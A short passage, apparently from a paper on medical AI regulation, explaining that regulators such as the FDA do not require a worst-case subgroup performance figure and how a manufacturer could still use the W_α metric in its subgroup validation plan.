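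None of these regulators asks for a worst-case figure over continuous attributes, not even the FDA, which funded the sepsis study and some of whose staff helped to develop AFISP. A manufacturer can still use W_α within the existing rules by searching its development data for badly served groups, naming them in its subgroup plan and testing the model on them with data not used in the search. If it wants to submit the worst-case figure itself as evidence, it can discuss this with the FDA beforehand, as the draft encourages for novel validation methods.
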